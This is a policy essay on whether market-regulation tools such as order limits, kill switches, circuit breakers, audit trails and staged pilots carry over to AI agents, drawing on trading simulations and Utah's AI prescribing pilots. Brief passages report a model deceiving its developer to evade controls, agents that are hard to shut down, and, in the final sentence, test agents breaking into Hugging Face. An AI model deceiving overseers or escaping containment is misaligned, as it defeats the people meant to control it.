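Banks have long practised model-risk management: they rate how much damage a quantitative model could do, validate it before use and review it periodically. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that these steps assume a stable model and so do not work for generative and agentic AI. An agent validated in January may behave differently by March because it has learned from its trades or because other agents now respond to it differently. Goldstein (2026), one of the economists who studied trading programs that learned not to compete, also says that AI's autonomy makes it "quite distinct from previous technologies".

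This is a strong objection to one-time approval, but a weaker one to limits on what a program may do. A $2 million position limit works the same way whether the order comes from a fixed formula or a learning agent. Kurshan and colleagues keep such limits in their own proposal, which has four layers:

- modules beside each model that enforce constraints within milliseconds
- controls run by the firm
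- regulators' own AI agents, which watch anonymised data from many firms
- independent auditors

The modules would do much the same job as pre-trade checks. The regulators' agents would need something like a live audit trail, but the existing audit trail collects records after the event.

US bank regulators have also concluded that their guidance does not fit agents. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing model-risk guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts them outside the new guidance. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on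 banks' use of AI, including agents, but they do not appear to have done so yet.

Commentators interpret the exclusion in different but compatible ways. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that it leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points to a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on anything the guidance leaves out. Banks therefore still have to control their agents, but they and their examiners have no shared description of how to do that well.

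The OCC's definition of a model also omits rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which probably includes an order router like Knight's. Checking a model is a separate task from controlling the software that acts on its output, and an agent needs both.

### Trading agents without trading controls

Evidence from published trading agents supports both sides. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs built on language models. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs had released code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Brokers and trading firms have had to apply comparable controls to conventional algorithms for years.

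To people who doubt that the lessons carry over, this shows that experience stays with the firms that regulators supervise, while new builders start without it. Supporters can reply that the missing controls are well known and that someone only has to add them. The designs are also research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order. If someone connected one to a broker, its orders would have to pass the broker's checks, but those checks would not stop it from selling everything it owned because of a false report.

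Wang and Saxena tested what might happen without such controls. They showed three language models a false headline saying that the SEC was investigating a company. Two models sold every time and the third sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. In a simulated market, 400 agents that behaved this way each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The headline lowered the price by about 9.6 percent on average. A conventional program that sold 120,000 shares, as many as all the agents held, lowered the price by only 2.6 percent because it spread the sales over ten minutes.

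In 300 runs with the headline, the simulated price bands never paused trading, because the average price that set them fell too. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average over the past five minutes is then $96.80, so a band 5 percent below that average is at $91.96, just under the current price. The result may be too pessimistic about real bands, which move only after the average has changed by at least 1 percent. In the same fall, the price would reach a real band at $94.05 after about three minutes.

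Controls closer to the agents worked better. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes, without consulting the model, when the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. It cut the average fall after the headline to 1.1 percent. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3 percent loss also helped. But when agents instead sold automatically at a 3 percent loss, each wave of sales set off the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Portfolio insurers followed a similar rule in 1987.

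The simulation is better evidence of how such a crash could happen than of how likely it is. When the agents' decision times varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 13 percent of runs, instead of all of them. With 600 agents, the figure was 97 percent. Wang and Saxena also gave every agent the order freeze and loss limit, but in practice only some brokers might add them.

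### Testing the controls one at a time

Each control worked in markets because of conditions that may not exist elsewhere.

| Control | What it relied on in markets | An agent that trades | An agent that writes software, sends messages or buys goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits | A common gateway, and orders with a price and size | Holds | Holds for payments, rarely for messages or code |
| Kill switches | Orders and trades that someone can cancel | Holds for waiting orders | Varies by task |
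| Circuit breakers | A price that signals trouble, and exchanges that can stop everyone | Holds | Rarely holds |
| Testing before release | Code that stays the same | Mostly fails | Mostly fails, though people can test the software an agent writes |
| Audit trails | A duty to report in a common format | Holds for orders, but not for the reasons behind them | Separate records, usually with no common duty |
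| Liability of a licensed firm | A known owner | Clear for the broker, unclear for the developer | Usually no licensed firm |

Limits on trading orders carry over best to agents' purchases. As Wang and Saxena point out, payment systems apply transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks to both people and agents, so an agent that someone has tricked still faces controls it cannot get around by persuasion. These checks do not test whether a purchase is sensible, so an agent with a $500 limit can still book the wrong non-refundable flight for $450.

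Limits on quantity are less effective for messages and software. A mail provider can block an agent that sends 10,000 e-mails in an hour, but one e-mail can leak a customer list and one line of code can delete a database. Limits on permissions are more useful. meelod suggests, for example, that an agent that proposes a software change should not automatically be able to deploy it.

Something has to enforce those permissions, and agents outside markets pass through many gateways, such as mail providers, payment networks and code repositories. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes emerging standards that could help, including an authorisation framework for the Model Context Protocol, which Robinhood's customers use to connect their agents. A standard that developers can ignore gives less protection than a broker that every order must pass through. Making a standard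 compulsory also has a drawback, because agents that rely on central registries would depend on a few gatekeepers, as the Harvard JOLT Digest warns. US stock exchanges accept that dependence by admitting only registered brokers as members.

A market kill switch works because unfilled orders wait at an exchange, where a firm can cancel them. An agent is harder to stop, according to A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication. If someone takes a data centre offline, backups may take over, queued tasks may continue, and other systems may carry on with actions the agent has already started. Stopping the agent therefore also means cutting off its access to those systems. Whether people can undo an agent's actions depends on the task. A shop can cancel an order before dispatch, and developers can restore an earlier version of a program, but nobody can undo the sending of an e-mail that the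 recipient has already read.

Zittrain's step limit would stop an agent even if nobody noticed a problem. At 200 tool uses a day, the rough average at Robinhood, an agent limited to 256 steps would stop about every 31 hours. A customer who has to restart it that often may soon do so without checking what it has done. The agent may also do serious harm in a single step.

Circuit breakers carry over least well. Exchanges can watch one index and stop trading everywhere when it falls too far. The Amazon sellers also produced a price that showed something was wrong, but nobody had a duty to watch it. Other harms are harder to detect from a single number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes someone who fraudulently collected more than $10 million in Spotify royalties by automating the creation and streaming of music. A platform can count streams, but a high count may only mean that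 a song is popular.

A general pause would also do more harm outside markets. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but stopping every agent that sends messages could delay a hospital's urgent instructions to a patient. A narrower pause might work in payments. A payment network could pause agents' purchases when fraud reports jump, since it can track those reports and controls the system that handles the purchases.

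Testing before release is unreliable for almost any agent, because its behaviour can change afterwards, whether through an update to the model or through the agent's own memory. Aldridge and colleagues describe a trading agent called FinMem that stores daily news, quarterly reports and annual reports in separate layers of memory and draws on them when it trades. After six months of news, it may respond differently even if nobody has changed the model. When an agent writes software, a company can at least test the new code by running it in a separate system and releasing it to a few users first, much as trading firms begin with small pilot trades. The company has no comparable way to test how a customer will react to an agent's e-mail.

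Many of the records needed for an audit trail already exist. Software teams can keep a history of each change, and payment companies record purchases. But if an agent reads an e-mail, changes a program and pays a supplier, an investigator may have to match records from three companies. The SEC faced the same difficulty in 2010, but it at least had the power to order a common format. Zittrain notes that nobody has an inventory of where AI models are in use, and suggests giving agents something like a licence plate that only the authorities could trace to an owner. The customer code in the securities audit trail already works in a similar way.

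Zittrain suggests encouraging people to label their agents by capping the liability of those who do. The cap could make agents easier to trace but weaken their owners' incentive to control them.

Liability carries over in principle, because it doesn't depend on prices or fixed code. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) analyses AI agents using the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Securities regulators deal with that problem partly by holding registered firms responsible for their programs. Outside finance, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists open questions about how industry standards could help courts judge negligence and how existing law on principals and agents should apply.

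Some professions already hold their members responsible for work they delegate to an agent. Wang and Saxena note that courts hold lawyers responsible for every citation in the filings they sign, though this protects clients only if the lawyers check what the agent wrote. Most people who use an agent to write software or send messages don't have a professional licence that could be revoked.

Lawmakers can create some of the missing conditions by requiring a gateway, a label or a responsible owner, just as they required securities brokers to register. But they cannot make a leaked secret private again, or hold an agent's behaviour fixed without making it much less useful. Regulators borrowing from market regulation would therefore do better to start with permissions, records and liability than with a general circuit breaker.

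### Are regulators overconfident?

A failure shows false confidence only if the people responsible had believed their safeguards were better than the evidence supported. Nobody seems to have measured regulators' confidence the way Zollo measured bank managers' confidence, so the evidence has to come from what they said and did. That evidence shows more false confidence in firms than among regulators.

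The clearest examples of false confidence involve paperwork. Knight's managers signed certifications even though a required limit was missing, and the SEC had been too optimistic about brokers' existing controls. Citigroup's British supervisor saw the bank's weakness before the 2022 error but did not get the bank to act in time, so that case shows a failure to intervene rather than false confidence.

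The evidence that quiet years mislead regulators is weaker. American circuit breakers went nine years without a halt, but by 1995 regulators were already concerned that the thresholds had become too low, and they were slow to act on that concern. The annual review of price bands may be a better example of regulators being misled. The exchanges and FINRA compare the number of pauses with the previous year's and see no need for changes. This comparison can hardly show whether the bands help or harm, though no later failure has yet proved the reviewers wrong.

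Treating a new product as an old one has done more damage. In 2015, price bands that suited company shares kept dealers from correcting the prices of funds. Officials could repeat the mistake with agents. The CFTC says on its AI web page that the firms it regulates "have long relied on predictive technologies", and the SEC's chairman places AI in a line of tools that includes the telegraph. Both descriptions suit a program that forecasts prices or detects fraud, but officials would be wrong to conclude from them that an agent that chooses its own actions needs no new checks. The US bank regulators avoided that error by leaving agents out of their guidance, but they have issued nothing else to cover them.

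Several cases count against the charge. The SEC responded to the gaps in its records within weeks of the Flash Crash. It also tested its own short-selling rule and then repealed it. Officials have warned about learning programs before any is known to have caused a market failure. China's regulator had no experience of its own with circuit breakers that could have made it overconfident. Its mistake was to ignore what Americans had already published.

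The Bank of England may have corrected itself in time. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Breeden's speech followed "years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient" to deal with AI risks. Breeden said that those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything an agent does. She raised possible controls before a crash had forced the Bank to consider them, though she did not propose a rule.

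## What would make gradual deployment teach regulators something

AI developers often argue that gradual deployment, which means releasing a technology in steps of increasing scale, autonomy or capability, gives public bodies time to learn. Robinhood did this by letting customers' agents trade only shares at first. But regulators learn little from a step if nobody has decided what to measure, or if the next step comes before they can respond.

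### OpenAI's argument and what it assumes

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes a well-known argument for gradual deployment. The company planned to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each. It said a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology and "to put regulation in place". It also said that planning without experience was hard because most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

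OpenAI later became more confident in this approach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to regard its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was itself gradual deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what they knew then. Brundage's argument is stronger, because a developer that takes small steps only when it already knows the danger is not using them to learn.

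OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is more cautious about pace. The company now wants an organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences can keep up. OpenAI thereby concedes that releasing AI gradually may not leave enough time between steps.

A gradual release is almost certainly better than a sudden one, but it is enough only if small failures come before large ones and resemble them, someone notices the small failures, and regulators can change the rules before the next step.

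Small failures often come first when the fault lies inside one firm. Knight Capital lost $7.5 million by quoting prices from test data, and ten months later it lost more than $460 million. But there may be no warning when the harm comes from many programs acting together. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, when agents had varied decision times, crashes were uncommon with 400 agents and almost certain with 600. A regulator who watched the number rise slowly to 400 would have seen a mostly calm market and had little reason to block further increases.

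Even when small failures happen, the public and other regulators may not hear of them. For *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok searched public AI incident databases in December 2024 and found that several algorithmic trading incidents that had appeared in the news or on regulators' websites were missing. The databases rely on volunteers and news reports, while financial firms report most incidents to their regulators in confidence. For an agent that manages someone's e-mail, there may be no regulator to receive such reports.

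The third assumption did not hold for the price bands. They had been in use for more than two years before August 2015, but regulators had not learned from pauses in company shares on ordinary days what would happen when hundreds of funds stopped trading at once.

### Years for a rule, months for a model

The fourth assumption depends on how quickly regulators can act. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November, according to the 11 November issue of the Epoch Brief, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The newer model set a record on an index that combines many tests of ability.

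If one such release came every five months, the temporary trading pauses introduced five weeks after the Flash Crash would have arrived well within a single model generation. The first market-wide halts took a year, or about two generations. The full price bands took four years, or nearly ten generations, and the audit trail took 14 years, or more than 30.

Each generation can also do longer tasks. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that in a few years AI went from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Longer tasks usually mean more actions between human checks, so a rule that assumes frequent checks can go out of date. OpenAI believes AI systems may do a significant part of its research by March 2028, which may further shorten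 the time between generations.

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because regulators don't need a new rule for every model. Order limits, for example, work with any model. The mismatch matters most for rules that describe a technology or depend on a test of one version. Regulators need some way to change the conditions in those rules without a full rulemaking.

### What a quiet period proves

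When a new system has caused no harm, its developer will naturally want to move to the next step. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves. If each use of a system has the same chance *p* of failing, and the uses are independent of one another, then the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

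(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called the 95 percent upper bound.

This applies to a pilot in Utah. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, 95 percent agreement with physicians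 and no serious adverse events.

If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent, which would mean 120 serious events if 20,000 people then used the service. The true rate is probably far lower, because the AI is allowed to choose only from creams and similar treatments with a long safety record. Most of the confidence in the pilot therefore comes from what doctors already knew about the drugs, and the 500 patients add only a little.

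The first stage must last at least four weeks, but acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so Nolla could move to the second stage before anyone knows whether the first 100 patients got better.

An AI could also meet the 95 percent agreement target by luck. If physicians would agree with it in 93 percent of all cases, it would still reach the target in about three out of ten samples of 100 cases.

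### Why thousands of copies are not thousands of trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that uses are independent. Two acne patients have different skin, so the AI might misjudge one and not the other. But if it can't recognize one kind of rash, it will make the same mistake with every patient who has that rash, and there may be no such patient among the first 500.

A standard correction for related observations shows how much this matters. If *r* measures how strongly failures go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when all uses fail or succeed as one, then *n* uses count as roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 10,000 uses without a failure:

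| How strongly failures go together (*r*) | Independent uses they count as | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | About 900 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | About 100 | 3% |

In the last row, more copies would hardly help, since even a million uses would count as about 100. Nobody knows the value of *r* for a deployed agent, and it differs by kind of failure. It will be low for failures caused by a typing error in a customer's instruction and close to 1 for failures caused by a false headline that every copy reads in the same minute.

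For failures of the second kind, it makes more sense to count days than accounts. The US stock market was open on about 87 days between 27 May 2026, when Robinhood launched agentic accounts, and the end of September, when it had more than 150,000 of them. Even if customers' agents disturbed the market on none of those days, and each day was an independent test, the chance of a disturbance could still be 3.4 percent a day, or about one every six weeks. Robinhood also had fewer agentic accounts on most of those days than it did at the end of September.

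A new model version weakens the old record too. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the state would have to decide how many of those patients still counted.

### Choosing the measures and the steps in advance

Regulators learn more from each step if they decide beforehand what they will measure and which results would stop the next step. The SEC decided beforehand what to measure in its trials with stocks, but a court faulted it over the fee trial partly because it had not said what it would do with the results.

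Utah temporarily relaxes a rule for one company mainly to find out whether the rule should change, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company may propose its own safety targets, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. A company that misses a target does not advance. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a physician for approval.

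The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's permission to 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm from the AI's output. Robinhood's disclaimers, by contrast, put all the risk of an agent's orders on the customer. A company that has to pay for harm has more reason to look for it, but also more reason to dispute that the AI caused it.

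An older pilot shows how such a plan changes. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, and the AI could renew 192 drugs. That averages little more than one patient per drug in the first stage. The state later required each group of medications to reach 250 prescriptions before advancing, and removed two drugs from the list. The new condition is much better, and the office could make the change by amending a contract instead of rewriting a regulation.

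The same flexibility can weaken the evidence. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it and Doctronic had agreed to adjust what data the company collected, putting safety first and leaving most measures of benefit for later. That order is sensible, but it means the state could loosen oversight before knowing whether patients benefit. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although in a separate test, outside specialists who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. Both findings can be true because few ordinary patients try to trick the software.

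TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The 91 percent agreement rate is below the 95 percent that Nolla must reach, and it comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review.

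Nolla will eventually move to monthly sampling, which is good at finding steady errors but slow. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous. A 10 percent sample would miss all five in about 59 percent of months. Over six months, the chance of missing all 30 falls to about 4 percent.

### Hearing about the failures that almost happened

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they can supply cases to study when the record is short and contains few or no accidents. Aviation has the best-known system for collecting them. Gupta and colleagues describe how pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence. NASA runs the system, so the reports don't go straight to the regulator that could suspend a pilot's licence.

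Gupta and colleagues say the voluntary reporting system contributed to a 95 percent fall in deaths in commercial aviation over two decades. Aircraft, training and navigation also improved in that time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the reports. Voluntary reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because not all pilots file them.

The three researchers propose a database in which regulators would share details of AI trading incidents across borders. It would cover trades by AI that moved a price by more than 5 percent or moved trading volume more than 20 percent above or below its 30-day average. To protect firms' secrets, it would leave out dates and times. The thresholds would make the database less useful by excluding near misses, even though the researchers admire the reporting of near misses in aviation. Leaving out times would also make it less useful, because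 a regulator could not see that ten firms' agents had all sold in the same minute. The researchers tried the design on 2,999 invented incidents. The test shows that software can sort such records, but any pattern it finds may come from the way the researchers invented the data.

New laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover disasters. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's definition also includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. These laws would rarely cover an agent that buys the wrong company's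 shares, even if it did so for a thousand customers.

Brokers could fill some of that gap cheaply. Every order they block under the Market Access Rule is a near miss. A broker with a separate connection for agents could report how many agent orders it blocked each month and why. The numbers would leave out orders that look normal but rest on a misreading. They would still show whether a new model made more mistakes than the last one, and they would not depend on anyone admitting a mistake.

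### Supervised tests and simulated agents

Under the AI Live Testing scheme run by Britain's FCA, a firm that is ready to use an AI system can try it under real conditions with the regulator's support. FCA staff can see how the system behaves with actual customers, which they could not learn from the self-assessments that European rules require. But firms volunteer for the scheme, and those with the weakest controls have the least reason to volunteer. Firms are also likely to take more care while the regulator is watching, as the SEC's economists suspected of short sellers in 2005. The FCA should therefore learn a lot about careful use but little about typical use. It could correct for this by picking some firms at random for a similar but shorter inspection.

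Regulators can't safely include a market crash in a live test, so central banks are trying simulation, which is the closest thing regulators have to a controlled experiment on the whole market. In projects like the Bank of England's with the BIS Innovation Hub, researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change one feature at a time, such as the share of agents that use the same model.

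Simulation results depend on how researchers build the agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, changing the agents' decision times alone turned a crash from certain to occasional. Gradual deployment would let supervisors check such models. Before brokers let agents trade options, for example, supervisors could use a simulation to predict how often the agents will buy and sell the same security within a minute of each other, and record the prediction. A few months later, they could compare it with the orders brokers received from agents. If the prediction was badly wrong, they would know not to trust the simulation's results about crashes.

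### Review dates, and people to do the reviewing

Scheduled reviews help prevent rules from going out of date unnoticed. The thresholds for the 1988 trading halts shrank for years because no one was required to update them. By contrast, a pilot in Utah lasts at most 12 months, and the ordinary rule then applies again unless the office grants an extension, which it can do up to twice. The SEC's wider tick size for small companies also ended on schedule. An expiry date forces someone to make a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the decision is good. A review can also happen on time and still be uninformative, like the yearly report on price bands.

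Every method here needs staff who can read the data and argue with the companies that supply it. US market regulators have fewer of these people than they did two years ago. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that 871 employees left the SEC in the fiscal year ending September 2025, about 18 percent of its workforce. The division that oversees exchanges and brokers lost 60 of its 276 people, and the division of economists, which analyses trials like the one on short selling, lost 23 of 191. By January 2026 the SEC had about 4,000 employees. Gillison reports in a news article that the SEC's workforce fell much more steeply than that of the federal government as a whole.

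Staff counts understate the loss of expertise if the most experienced people leave first. Of 61 SEC employees whom GAO interviewed, 33 said that colleagues who left had unique knowledge or special expertise. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but the SEC had offered early retirement, which appeals to people with long service. Some of them may remember why the numbers in a rule were chosen. The SEC has since identified skill gaps and sent the government a plan for new hiring.

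The CFTC's staff has shrunk by 25 percent since January 2025, according to Banking Dive. Its chairman says the agency is hiring, but it was reportedly still offering buyouts in June 2026. Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC* describes plans that would shrink both the CFTC and the SEC further. The remaining staff can use AI to search records faster, which may make up for some of the loss. But AI will not help them much in a meeting with a developer who knows the model far better than they do.

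### Cost, delay and capture

A careful pilot is expensive. Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month, which almost certainly does not cover having two physicians review each early prescription. A company can afford these reviews for 100 patients to enter a market, but if regulators required them for 10,000, only the largest companies could take part.

More evidence also takes more time. To show that serious harm occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 independent uses without a serious harm. Nolla's first two stages cover 500 patients in at least 12 weeks. At that pace, it would need almost 14 years, as long as the audit trail took. Larger stages would be quicker but would expose more people to an unproven system. Meanwhile, patients who can't get an appointment with a dermatologist would go without a service that might be safe. A regulator therefore has to choose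 how rare a harm it needs to rule out, and 500 patients may be plenty if the harm is skin irritation from a cream.

Capture is harder to deal with. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees, and one that depends on companies for its data is especially at risk. Utah's office is officially meant to learn, protect the public and foster innovation, so a successful pilot also reflects well on the office. Some of the most useful pressure on it came from the state's medical licensing board, which gained nothing from the success of the Doctronic pilot. The board wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The pilot continued, but the board now has a working group that sees proposals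 before the state approves them, and the office plans to have outside evaluators vet new ones.

In the commentary *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Bressman (2026) calls the whole method a flawed regulatory playbook. Bressman wants AI tools that work like clinicians to meet a common standard before they practise, as doctors do. Separate agreements with separate companies do produce results that are hard to compare, but pilots are one way to find out what a common standard should test. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the same scrutiny. This would be a greater danger for a general-purpose agent than for Nolla's acne service, because an update can give the agent abilities that nobody asked about when it was approved.

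A regulator can use the 3/*n* rule to work out how many uses without a failure it needs to see, but this approach is suitable only if a failure along the way would be bearable. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has kept emergency care and controlled substances out of its pilots. For an agent that could help someone make a weapon or disable a power grid, regulators have to rely on tests in a sealed environment before release, because the first real failure could be a disaster. The environment's seal also needs testing, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.
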